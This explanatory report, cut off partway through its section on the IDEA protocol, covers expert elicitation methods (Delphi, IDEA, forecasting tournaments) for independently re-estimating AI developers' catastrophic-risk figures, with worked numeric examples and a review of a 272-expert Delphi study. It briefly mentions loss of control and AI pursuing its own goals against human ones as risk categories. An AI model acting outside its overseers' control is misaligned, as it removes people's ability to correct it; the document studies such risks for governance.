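# Delphi, the IDEA protocol and forecasting tournaments as ways to re-estimate AI risk independently

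## What it means to re-estimate an AI risk figure independently

Re-estimating an AI risk figure independently means asking people outside an AI developer for their own estimate of a risk that the developer has already estimated. The figure may be a probability, such as the chance that criminals will use a given model to carry out a major cyberattack within a year, or a quantity, such as the damage an attack would do. Other fields, including nuclear safety, have long used fixed procedures to collect expert judgment, a practice called elicitation. The three main candidates for AI are Delphi panels, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds; the IDEA protocol, in which they answer privately, discuss, and answer again; and forecasting tournaments, in which they compete for accuracy.

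### A developer's figure and a second one

In an invented example, a developer tells a regulator that its new model has a 2% chance per year of enabling a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion of damage. The figure comes from a risk model, which gives a number to each step in a chain from an AI capability to a harm. The developer estimates that twenty criminal groups will each try twice a year and that each attempt has a 0.05% chance of success. Those forty attempts give a yearly chance of just under 2%. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) build their models of AI-assisted cyberattacks from similar parts: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step of the attack succeeds, and the damage if every step succeeds.

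The regulator wants a second figure for the same question, but the question must first be made more precise. "Enabling" could refer to the total risk or only to the risk the model adds. If fifteen groups would have tried without the model, at the same odds, the yearly chance was already about 1.5%, and the model adds half a percentage point. A panel that reports 0.5% and a developer that reports 2% might therefore agree. Murray and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by estimating a baseline without AI and then the uplift, the increase in an attacker's success, reach or damage that comes from using an AI system. They add that the baseline step applies differently to loss of control, meaning harm from an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it, because that risk doesn't exist without the AI. Panellists also need to know which version of the model they are judging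 and whether its safeguards are on.

An actuary can check a model of flood risk against flood records. Nobody can do the same for AI risk because, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, their report on a workshop of twenty-two specialists, the catastrophes in question have not happened. Waiting would not help much either. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 82% if the true rate is 2% a year, and 98% if it is 0.2%. A decade without disaster would therefore barely help a regulator choose between two figures that differ by a factor of ten, and the model would have gone out of use long before the decade ended.

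Records of smaller events help with parts of the chain. Murray and colleagues rely heavily on base rates, the frequencies of similar past events, when they estimate risk without AI. For biological weapons, they treat the lack of attacks in recent years as an upper limit on the past rate, but that limit does not show how much a new model would raise the rate. Records are lacking for the link between the model and the harm. Jackson and colleagues note that the usual trackers of software vulnerabilities do not record what AI contributed to an attack, and that clean data on attacks without AI will get harder to find as attackers adopt AI tools.

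Experiments can fill some of the gap. A trial can measure how much better novice hackers do with a model than without it, but somebody still has to judge what a result with recruited novices implies for a criminal gang with a real target. Panels are asked questions of this sort, whose answers can't be looked up. In one example, Murray and colleagues ask roughly how likely it is that a cybercrime group with full access to a model could develop a particular type of malware, if a given coding task is the hardest the model can solve.

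### What a panellist hands over

A probability in this setting measures belief. Someone who gives an event a 2% probability is about as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of fifty without looking. Two people can give the same event different probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake, since they may know different things.

A single number doesn't show how sure a panellist is, so Murray and colleagues ask for four: a best guess, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and the panellist's confidence that the truth lies between those two. For the number of criminal groups that would try the attack, an answer might be 20, with a low of 8, a high of 60 and 80% confidence. The interval from 8 to 60 describes the panellist's uncertainty, not how much the number varies from year to year. A colleague who gives the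 same bounds with 50% confidence is much less sure, and an analyst has to account for that before combining the two answers.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About one in five of the things a well-calibrated person rates at 20% come true, and that person's 80% intervals contain the true value about eight times in ten. Calibration can't be judged from one forecast. It takes a long record, and a very long one for rare events. Over two hundred questions, a forecaster who rightly says 2% each time should see about four events, and one who says 2% when the truth is 4% should see about eight. That gap is only about two standard deviations, so even two hundred questions would leave some doubt about which forecaster is well calibrated.

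Nobody can check calibration until questions resolve, meaning that their true answers are known and forecasts can be scored. The question "Will a cyberattack do more than $1 billion of damage next year?" resolves within months of the year's end, though there may be some dispute over the damage figures. "Will this model enable such an attack?" may not resolve even if the attack happens, because investigators would have to determine how much the model contributed.

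### Independent of what?

People usually call a second estimate independent when it is independent of the developer. The obvious requirement is financial independence. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. Jackson and colleagues also list random assignment of evaluators among the arrangements worth studying. Staff matter too, since a panellist who hopes for a job at the company is hardly independent of it.

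Independent evidence is harder to secure than independent funding, because a panel with no financial ties to a developer may still know only what the developer has chosen to tell it. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI partly addresses this problem. Developers who sign its safety chapter (available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) commit to giving a number of outside model evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that count as no riskier than one already judged safe are exempt. The commitment doesn't extend this access to people who estimate the probability of harms, though they could read what the evaluators publish.

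Independence between panellists is a separate matter. It means that each panellist gives a first-round estimate before seeing anyone else's. If a well-known professor opens the meeting by saying the risk is "surely under 1%", the estimates that follow will partly reflect the professor's opinion. Herding means moving towards other people's estimates without having learned a reason to. An organiser can easily prevent it in the first round by collecting every answer before showing any.

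A regulator most needs independence of errors, which is also the hardest kind of independence to arrange. It means the panellists' mistakes do not all point the same way, so one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate in the combined estimate. A panel can be independent of the developer and still lack this entirely.

Suppose the regulator itself pays ten specialists with no ties to the developer and has each answer alone. They all read the same document, the developer's report on how its model did in hacking tests. Their estimates of the chance of success per attempt range from 0.03% to 0.07% and average 0.05%, which makes the panel's yearly figure 2%, the same as the developer's. This match doesn't confirm the developer's figure, because both rest on tests in which the model had too few tools and too little time. The true chance per attempt is 0.2%, which makes the right yearly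 figure nearly 8%. All ten specialists are too low for the same reason, and adding more who read the same report would not bring the average closer to the truth.

Testing can fail to draw out what a model can do, a common problem called under-elicitation, and signatories of the Code have to allow for it in their safety margins. The way the organiser frames the question can also lead panellists into a shared error. Many risk models cover only a handful of a vast number of attack scenarios, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that these models may in effect give lower bounds on the risk. A panel that only estimates numbers for the developer's list of scenarios will miss any the developer left out.

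An independent re-estimate should also check the assumptions about how the steps connect. If three steps each have a 30% chance and are unrelated, the chance that all three happen is 2.7%. But a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If success at the first step raises the chance of each of the other two to 80%, the chance of all three is about 19%. Panellists who estimate only the individual steps cannot correct the result if someone else then combines their numbers wrongly.

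The only real remedy for a lack of independence is a panel whose members have different training, different evidence and, where possible, different risk models. Such panels are hard to assemble because few people know both AI and a field such as malware well enough to answer, and those who do have probably read the same papers.

### Three ways to run the panel

Members of a Delphi panel do not meet. A facilitator sends out the question, collects estimates with written reasons, and returns an anonymous summary of the group's answers. Panellists revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers settle. Anonymity keeps panellists from agreeing with someone because of rank or charm, but the summary still shows them where the middle of the group lies.

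IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Panellists estimate alone, discuss their estimates together, and then each make a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second set mathematically. Murray and colleagues, who call it a modified Delphi, chose it for their work on cyberattacks. The discussion lets people trade evidence and discover that they had read the question differently, but it can also let a persuasive speaker sway the others.

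A forecasting tournament rewards accuracy by scoring each forecast once the answer is known. It uses a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Over time the scores identify superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments. Some participants in the workshop on risk modelling thought that these generalists could compete with specialists on certain estimates. The workshop did not settle whether they could judge how far a model's ability helps with one step of a cyberattack. Even if they could, the 2% question would resolve too late, if at all, for a score to inform the regulator's decision.

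| Feature | Delphi | IDEA protocol | Forecasting tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a panellist sees of other people's answers | An anonymous summary, usually with reasons | The group's first-round estimates | Varies: some organisers show a running group forecast, others hide it |
| When | After each round | After everyone has answered once | During the contest or only at the end |
| Do people talk? | No, they write to the facilitator | Yes, in one facilitated discussion | Sometimes, in teams or online comments |
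| What earns a reward | Taking part | Taking part | Accuracy, through scores and often prizes |
| What organisers usually publish | Final summary and spread, sometimes anonymous reasons | Combined figure with intervals, sometimes individual estimates | Forecasts and, after resolution, scores |

Practice varies a good deal within each design. An organiser can require written reasons in a tournament or score a Delphi panel on test questions, and either change may matter more than the choice of design.

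### What regulators require, and what they have tried

No rule requires most developers to produce a figure like the 2% in the example. Signatories of the EU Code commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, a category that includes biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to the copy of the chapter kept by the Future of Life Institute, acceptable forms for the estimate include a verdict such as "moderate" or "critical" and a grid of percentage ranges against ranges of damage in euros. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the estimate as combining test results, risk modelling and monitoring after release. A regulator who receives only "moderate" has no figure to compare with a panel's percentage.

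The Code lists expert panels and forecasts of general trends among the ways to gather background information. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and for this they may use probability distributions and forecasts pooled with other companies. The tiers are based on what a model can do, and including risk estimates in them is optional. The Code therefore allows group forecasts of when a capability will arrive, but leaves each company to choose its own method for estimating the chance of harm, provided that the method is "state of the art". Jackson and colleagues observe that the Code does not define this phrase and that there is no consensus on what it means.

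They find the same gap in other AI rules, most of which leave the method of assessment open. In their summary, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risk, meaning risk that could contribute to events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damages, and New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose safety frameworks.

European officials can now press for more. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month, some of them about safety and outside evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers fall short, the office can evaluate a model itself. It can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent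 experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, and it has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. These measures concern testing and independence from the developer. An evaluation measures what a model can do, so someone still has to estimate the probability of what would follow.

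As of early October 2026, no official body appears to have published a numeric re-estimate of a developer's risk figure by Delphi, the IDEA protocol or a tournament. The closest official discussion was in the taskforce where the Code's signatories meet the AI Office. At its third meeting, participants considered combining companies' forecasts of future capabilities into one industry view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The combined forecast would concern dates, and it would come from the developers themselves, who may well share the same blind spots. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, which covers the next meeting on 17 July 2026, does not mention the idea.

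Outside government, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI have used the method closest to independent re-estimation. They combined the IDEA protocol with a series of numbers linking benchmark scores to yearly damage, but they wrote their own scenarios and were not checking a developer's figure.

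## Delphi: anonymous rounds with written feedback

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reported an early trial of Delphi in their 1963 paper *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts*.

Besides curbing deference to rank, anonymity removes the pressure to agree with the majority. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) name both among their reasons for using Delphi to compare 24 AI risks. They also expect the rounds to clear up false disagreements, where people differ only because they read a definition differently. Their panel of 272 experts finished its last round in November 2025, and they have published dozens of the panellists' comments, so readers can see some of what happened between the first answers and the last.

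### From the first questionnaire to the report

A regulator could use Delphi to check the invented developer's estimate that one criminal attempt has a 0.05% chance of succeeding. The regulator would start by writing the question and trying it out on a few people, which catches mistakes with little effort. Saeri and colleagues had six experts think aloud while filling in a draft questionnaire, and learned that the $10 billion threshold for a catastrophic financial loss was too low. Estimates of current yearly damage had already passed it, so the team raised it to $100 billion.

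In the first round, each panellist submits an estimate and a written rationale for it. These estimates are the only ones in a Delphi that the other panellists have not influenced.

The facilitator's summary might then report a median (the middle answer when all are put in order) of 0.05%, with half of the answers between 0.02% and 0.1%, and add that one panellist thinks the developer gave the model too little time in its hacking tests. That comment is the most useful part because the other panellists can check it, whereas from the median they learn only how far their own answers are from the middle.

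In the second round, some facilitators ask anyone whose estimate is still far from the middle of the group to explain why, and include the explanations in the next summary.

Delphi studies usually stop either after a fixed number of rounds or when the answers settle. A fixed number is simpler, and answers can also settle because people are tired of the questionnaire. Continuing until the panel agrees is a bad rule for re-estimating a risk, because each extra round puts more pressure on whoever still disagrees. The organiser will eventually report agreement unless funding runs out first.

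The final report should include the first-round answers as well as the last-round ones, so that readers can tell whether the panel agreed from the start or came to agree later. Agreement from the start is stronger evidence.

Even a complete record of this kind shows only how much people agreed. To learn whether the rounds also made this panel's answers more accurate, an organiser has to compare the error of the first-round median with that of the final median on questions with known answers. Nobody knows the true chance of success per attempt, but the organiser could mix in questions that do have answers, such as cybercrime figures that the panellists haven't yet seen.

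### What counts as agreement

Organisers have to choose a rule for when a group agrees, because there is no natural cutoff. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable various groups are to each AI risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. According to the methods section, a rating counted as agreed if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were on the median. The supplement gives the second figure as 50%, and the chart captions mention only the 90% condition.

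These versions can give different results. Suppose 100 experts rate how vulnerable hospitals are to leaks of patient data. Fifty-five answer 4, twenty answer 3, eighteen answer 5 and seven answer 1 or 2. The median is 4, and 93 answers are within a point of it. The panel has agreed according to the captions and the supplement, but not according to the methods section. Now suppose forty-nine answer 2, two answer 3 and forty-nine answer 4. The median is 3 and every answer is within a point of it, so the captions' rule counts this as complete agreement even though the panel is split between 2 and 4.

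The choice of rule also affects apparent findings. Saeri and colleagues report agreement on 81% of the ratings of AI developers, users and other actors where the median was 5, "extremely vulnerable", against 14% where it was 3. They conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. They may be right, but part of the gap could be arithmetic. When the median on a five-point scale is 5, more than half of the panel must have answered 5, because there are no higher answers to offset the lower ones. Such a rating automatically passes the supplement's 50% condition. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee this, as the split panel shows. The 90% condition has the opposite effect, because only two points on the scale are within one of 5, while three are within one of 3.

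None of these rules would suit a probability. If the regulator counted answers within one percentage point of the median as agreement, a panel with estimates from 0.01% to 0.9% and a median of 0.05% would be in full agreement, although its highest estimate is ninety times its lowest. For rare events the rule has to use ratios, such as requiring 90% of answers to be within a factor of three of the median.

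### Agreement that the procedure produces

Loose definitions and thin feedback can both cause false consensus, meaning agreement that comes from the procedure and isn't supported by the evidence. For example, five panellists might estimate the chance of success per attempt and get back only the median from the facilitator. Each assumes that the others know something and moves halfway towards the median, twice.

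| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist A | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| Panellist B | 0.02% | 0.035% | 0.043% |
| Panellist C | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Panellist D | 0.1% | 0.075% | 0.063% |
| Panellist E | 0.5% | 0.275% | 0.163% |
| Median | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Mean | 0.136% | 0.093% | 0.072% |
| Yearly chance from the mean, with forty attempts | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.8% |

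The highest estimate starts at fifty times the lowest and ends at about four times, although nobody has learned anything about malware. The median never moves, so a report that gives only the median and the shrinking spread would make the panel look increasingly confident in the developer's figure. The mean, however, falls by almost half. In the earlier version of this example, the true chance was 0.2%, and the developer's tests were too weak to show it. If panellist E was the one who knew the tests were weak, the procedure has discarded most of what E knew.

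A chart of all the answers would have shown that E's was apart from the others, and a comment from E would have given the others a reason to raise their estimates. With this kind of feedback, people can still follow the crowd, but they can also change their answers in response to someone's reasoning.

Agreement can also rise because panellists leave. Suppose twenty panellists rate an item and sixteen answer within a point of the median. Agreement is 80%, so the item fails a 90% threshold. Before the last round, three of the other four leave, perhaps because they are tired of explaining their answers. Sixteen of the remaining seventeen are now within a point of the median, which is 94%, so the item passes although nobody has changed an answer. An organiser can guard against this by counting the last answers of people who left, or by publishing the result with and without those answers.

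### The panel of 272

Saeri and colleagues ran their three rounds in September, October and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. Most of the core team work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or the University of Queensland. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three rounds and 58 (21%) did not. Saeri and colleagues don't compare the two groups' answers in the paper's text.

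It isn't clear whether the final figures include panellists who dropped out. Panellists rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and Saeri and colleagues report between 34 raters, for environmental harm, and 163, for lack of transparency. These counts exactly match the number who claimed each kind of expertise among all 272 panellists. Either the results still include the last answers of those who dropped out, or the final round had fewer raters than the paper reports.

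The team approached 826 people through direct invitations and participants' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other participants came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks, for which no response rate is available. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than experts in general. They add that panellists answered only on their own specialities, where they may be especially worried.

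Experts qualified with two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy. They did not have to show a record of accurate forecasts. Nine panellists worked for leading AI companies and twelve for governments, while the largest group came from universities. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues report that it did not influence the data or the analysis.

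Many panellists are among the paper's 188 co-authors, so readers know who they were but not who gave which answer. The co-authors include Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, whose group built the cyberattack models in the previous section, and Krystal Jackson and Deepika Raman, who wrote up the workshop on open problems in risk modelling. The field is small enough that a regulator who wanted one panel to build a risk model and another to check it would find some of the same people among the candidates for both.

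### What the probabilities measure

For each risk, panellists spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and again assuming that they make "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts" to address the risk. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

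The five risks with the highest average severity came out as follows in the figures from Saeri and colleagues.

| Risk | Raters | Chance of catastrophe, carrying on as now (95% interval) | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 80 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
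| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

The estimate for AI pursuing its own goals against human ones, the risk on the list closest to loss of control, fell from about 17% in the first scenario to 9% in the second. Of the 24 risks, 18 reached at least 10% in the first scenario, and all stayed above 5% in the second.

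Each percentage is the average of the panellists' probabilities. The interval around it shows how much that average would shift if the researchers drew a different set of similar experts. It does not show how uncertain the risk itself is, and it would be very narrow for a panel of a thousand people who all made the same mistake.

The intervals can still be used to estimate how much the panellists disagreed. For weapons and cyberattacks, an interval of that width from 84 people implies a standard deviation of roughly 29 percentage points, around an average of 21. Since nobody can answer below zero, many panellists must have been close to zero and a minority far above the average. For example, if three-quarters of the panel (63 people) had said 5% and the other 21 had said 69%, the average would be the same and the spread nearly the same. The real answers will be more varied than that, but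 Saeri and colleagues confirm that their experts "diverge sharply" about catastrophic outcomes, and that they disagreed more where no past events could guide them, as with misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

The study did not apply its rule for agreement to any of these probabilities, which are the numbers a regulator would want to compare with a developer's estimate. Saeri and colleagues reason that a rule designed for single ratings doesn't fit an answer spread over five levels. They are right about that rule, but the study could have used one based on ratios or on the share of panellists within some range. The study's formal consensus covers only who is vulnerable and who is responsible. Its web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, has a heading about experts judging that many risks could cause catastrophic outcomes, which a reader could easily mistake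 for agreement on the percentages.

That page also calls a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" under most established frameworks for governing risk. The paper argues much the same, but one footnote describes 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks and warns that small changes to the definitions of harm could move individual risks above or below it. Another footnote warns against adding the risks together. If eighteen separate catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The panel never estimated that combined chance, and the catastrophes would overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

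Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe. They acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, which is one reason a later section compares these results with those of other panels. They chose specialists anyway because they thought generalists would not know enough to rank 24 technical risks.

A more basic problem is that the panellists don't seem to have been answering the same question. Three of the published comments, on false information, cyberattacks and fraud, put the threshold for catastrophic loss at $20 billion, while the paper's scale sets it at $100 billion. The comments carry no identifying codes, so one person may have written all three. Whoever wrote them concluded that AI-assisted scams had already passed the catastrophic level. That implies an answer near 100%, which would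 considerably raise an average taken over 71 or 84 people.

Others were unsure what kind of loss to count. One panellist calculated that a million software engineers losing $100,000 each in a year of unemployment would qualify as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole was better off. The same panellist asked which level to choose for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, a range the scale leaves out. Another asked whether harm meant all the harm from a system or only the increase compared with a world without AI.

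The written rounds exposed these confusions, which counts in Delphi's favour, but didn't resolve them. A panellist who misreads a threshold in a meeting can be corrected within a minute, whereas in a Delphi the correction has to come through the facilitator, and here each round took a month. So many panellists struggled with the wording on one topic, the welfare of AI systems, that Saeri and colleagues left its results out of their charts.

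A regulator can't use the study as a second opinion on any developer's figure, because it doesn't concern a particular model and its category of weapons and cyberattacks covers everything from a government building autonomous weapons to one person misusing a chatbot. The study does offer experience of running a large Delphi on AI risk.

### Who moved, and why

The paper's text gives no figures for each round, so it doesn't show how far the panel's probabilities or ratings shifted between September and November. Counting the changed answers would require the public data. Until someone does that, the comments are the best evidence of any shift.

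Panellists saw the median, histograms (bar charts of how many people gave each answer), and the comments with names removed, with a summary above them. Language models helped to write the summaries, and the researchers checked them. At least one panellist argued directly with "the AI summary". The checking matters a good deal, because a summary that misrepresents the comments can mislead every panellist at once.

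Some people clearly changed their ratings because of what they read. One raised a rating of how vulnerable schools are to risks from interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly", agreeing with the other experts' comments and explaining that schools vary widely in technical resources, hold sensitive records and use many AI tools at once. This looks more like learning than herding, though a person can also find reasons after deciding to change a rating. Another panellist disagreed with the group, and raised several ratings after noticing that the group's were low and deciding that the group was too relaxed.

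Other panellists kept their ratings. One still rated regulators as only minimally responsible for AI-assisted fraud, arguing that judges aren't responsible for the crimes they try. Evidence about fraud can't settle that dispute, because it is about what "responsible" means. Saeri and colleagues say the same about their responsibility ratings in general, but regard disagreement about vulnerability as mostly factual. The comments suggest that this disagreement was also partly about what "vulnerable" means. One panellist objected that AI users aren't vulnerable to attacks on AI systems, because the attackers target developers and deployers, even though users suffer the results.

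Among the published comments, at least seven describe raising a rating and none clearly describes lowering one. The researchers picked the comments for being typical, distinct, concrete and clear, so they aren't a random sample. The pattern would still matter if it held in the full data, because panellists who volunteered out of worry about AI would have spent two rounds reading comments from other worried people. That could have raised their ratings even if no one had produced new evidence.

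Comments were anonymous, but some writers mentioned their credentials. One began "Having published on the topic", and another argued "from my deployer-side experience". A facilitator who wants to keep status out of the feedback has to remove such phrases, even though they might be relevant.

It is also unclear how often panellists received feedback on their severity probabilities. According to the methods section, they saw the first round's results in Round 2 and the second round's in Round 3. In the supplement, the sample feedback on vulnerability is labelled for both rounds, but the sample on severity is labelled Round 3 only. If that label is accurate, panellists had one chance to revise their probabilities after seeing other people's, so the study was in effect a two-round Delphi on the question that matters most for re-estimation.

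### Answers already filled in

Saeri and colleagues pre-filled the second and third questionnaires with each panellist's earlier answers to save them work. For each risk, a panellist rated the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor and fourteen industries, and the responsibility of the seven actors. That made 28 ratings per risk, on top of the probabilities. The average panellist claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks, and anyone who rated all eight gave well over 200 ratings.

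A form pre-filled with panellists' previous answers makes it easy to change nothing, and the data don't show whether a panellist reconsidered an unchanged answer or skipped it. Suppose 90 of 100 panellists return the same rating in the next round. If all 100 reread the question, 90% of those who reconsidered kept their rating. If only 20 reread it and the other 80 clicked through, half of those who reconsidered changed their rating. The organiser sees 90% stability in both cases, so a Delphi that stops when answers stop moving would stop too early in the second.

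Saeri and colleagues considered using stability as their test but judged that readers would find it harder to interpret. The problem still affects how to read the November figures, which may be closer to September's answers with a few changes than to the product of three rounds of reflection.

Pre-filling probably limits herding as well as learning, since a panellist who leaves an answer unchanged has not moved towards the group. This would help keep estimates independent and make agreement in the last round somewhat harder to manufacture. With blank forms, someone who has forgotten a rating of 3 may write 4 the next time without having changed their mind, and having to fill in two hundred empty boxes would lead more people to drop out.

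To find out how much of the stability is real, an organiser can give a random half of the panel blank forms and compare the two halves, or record whether panellists opened the feedback before keeping an answer. The paper doesn't report either check. A panel that checks a developer's figure has a much lighter task, with perhaps a dozen numbers to estimate. Its organiser can ask for each number afresh, then show the panellist the earlier answer and ask for a sentence explaining any difference.

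## IDEA: private estimates before and after a discussion

In the IDEA protocol, experts make private estimates, hold one discussion, and then make private estimates again. The discussion replaces Delphi's written feedback. Researchers in ecology and biosecurity developed the protocol for decisions that must be made without good data. *Who to Trust?* (Hemming and Burgman, 2018) introduces it to ecologists, who rely on expert judgment for questions such as how koala numbers are changing across Australia. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, a manual by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, gives the full procedure. Most of the protocol's parts already existed, and its designers added a fixed way of combining them.

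SaferAI has run the protocol with human experts on AI-enabled cybercrime twice. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the first study, a two-hour pilot. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) reports a longer study of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

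### Four questions for each number

Murray and colleagues ask each panellist for four answers in a fixed order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best guess, and their confidence in the interval, from 50% to 100%.

IDEA asks for the lowest and highest values before the best guess because someone who starts with a best guess of 30% tends to look for bounds close to 30%. Starting with the lowest value requires people to imagine what would make the attackers fail, then what would make them succeed, before they settle on a best guess.

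People told to give a 90% interval often make it much too narrow. Murray and colleagues, following the guide, let panellists choose their own bounds and then rate their confidence that the truth lies between them, which is supposed to reduce overconfidence. The 50% minimum for that rating makes sense because anyone who thinks the truth probably lies outside the interval should widen it.

In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues point out that experts asked for a "best guess" tend to report the value they think most likely, which isn't always the average of the values they think possible. The panellist who expected 20 criminal groups gave a low of 8 and a high of 60. If those bounds were absolute limits, a formula the study uses for such quantities would put the average at (8 + 4 × 20 + 60) / 6, or about 25. Most of the uncertainty is on the high side, so an organiser who treats 20 as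 the average will underestimate the number of attacks.

### Putting the intervals on a common footing

Panellists choose their own confidence levels, so their intervals are not directly comparable. Suppose one panellist gives a step in an attack a 30% chance of success, with bounds of 20% and 50%, and is 60% confident in that interval. Another has the same best guess but gives bounds of 15% and 55% and is 95% confident. The second interval is 10 points wider, but the second panellist is also much more confident in it.

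A simple remedy is to choose a target confidence level and stretch or shrink every interval around its best guess. If B is the best guess, L and U are the lower and upper bounds, C is the stated confidence and S is the target, the rule is:

new lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper bound = B + (U − B) × S/C

With a target of 80%, the first panellist's ratio is 80/60, or 1.33. The 10 points below the best guess become 13.3 and the 20 points above it become 26.7, which gives an interval of about 17% to 57%. The second panellist's ratio is 80/95, or 0.84, so the interval shrinks to about 17% to 51%. With both intervals adjusted to 80% confidence, the second panellist is more certain than the first.

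This rule assumes that an interval's width grows in proportion to confidence, which is only roughly true. If the first panellist's uncertainty followed a bell curve on each side of the best guess, moving from 60% to 80% would multiply the distances from that guess by 1.52 and give about 15% to 60%. The error is worse for larger changes in confidence. Moving from 50% to 90% multiplies the distances by 1.8 under the rule but by 2.4 under a bell curve. An organiser should therefore pick a target close to the levels the panellists stated.

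Rare events cause a more serious problem. Suppose a panellist puts the chance of success per attempt at 0.05%, with bounds of 0.01% and 0.2% and 50% confidence. Rescaling to 90% gives an upper bound of 0.32% and a lower bound of −0.02%, which is impossible. Working with ratios avoids negative numbers. The lower bound is the best guess divided by 5, and the upper bound is the best guess multiplied by 4. Raising 5 and 4 to the power 1.8 gives roughly 18 and 12, so the interval becomes 0.003% to 0.6%. At the invented example's forty attempts a year, the top of the range is a yearly chance of 12% with the first method and 22% with the ratio method. The organiser should choose the method before seeing any answers.

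Rescaling also assumes that panellists' stated confidence is accurate. If a panellist's "60%" intervals contain the truth only 30% of the time, the rescaled intervals will be too narrow as well.

In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues fitted a curve to each panellist's four answers, keeping the curves for probabilities between 0 and 100%. They then combined the panellists' estimates by drawing random values from one person's curves at a time, which a later section explains.

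### What the discussion is for

Before the meeting, the facilitator collects the first-round estimates, calculates the median for each question and identifies the questions on which panellists differ most. The meeting focuses on those questions. In the pilot, Murray and colleagues say the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous language, encourage critical thinking and share evidence, and they do not list agreement as an aim. Panellists receive a summary afterwards, and Murray and colleagues state that nobody has to change an answer.

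In the Delphi example, the five panellists' estimates of the chance of success per attempt ran from 0.01% to 0.5%. The facilitator asks the panellists with the lowest and highest estimates to explain their reasoning. The lowest had pictured a bank with its own security team, while the highest had pictured a small manufacturer. They had answered different questions, so the organiser specifies the target and the gap shrinks.

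Suppose two experts' estimates still differ by a factor of three after the discussion, because one thinks hacking tests predict real attacks and the other doesn't. No evidence available in the meeting can settle this. If the panel had to agree, the more patient or more senior expert would probably get their way, and the regulator would never learn that the answer depends on this one assumption. IDEA organisers combine the second estimates mathematically so that neither expert has to give in.

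The ransomware panel noticed a less obvious ambiguity. AI might help weak criminal groups a good deal and strong ones hardly at all, but weak groups may also carry out fewer attacks. The size of the uplift then depends on whether experts average over groups or over attempts. In an invented example, 100 weak groups make one attempt each, and AI raises their success rate from 10% to 20%. Ten strong groups make twenty attempts each and succeed half the time with or without AI. The average success rate rises from 14% to 23% over groups, but only from 37% to 40% over attempts. Two experts who agree on every fact could therefore give very different answers, and a facilitator who hears both can tell them which average the risk model needs. Here it is the average over attempts, since the model multiplies it by the number of attempts.

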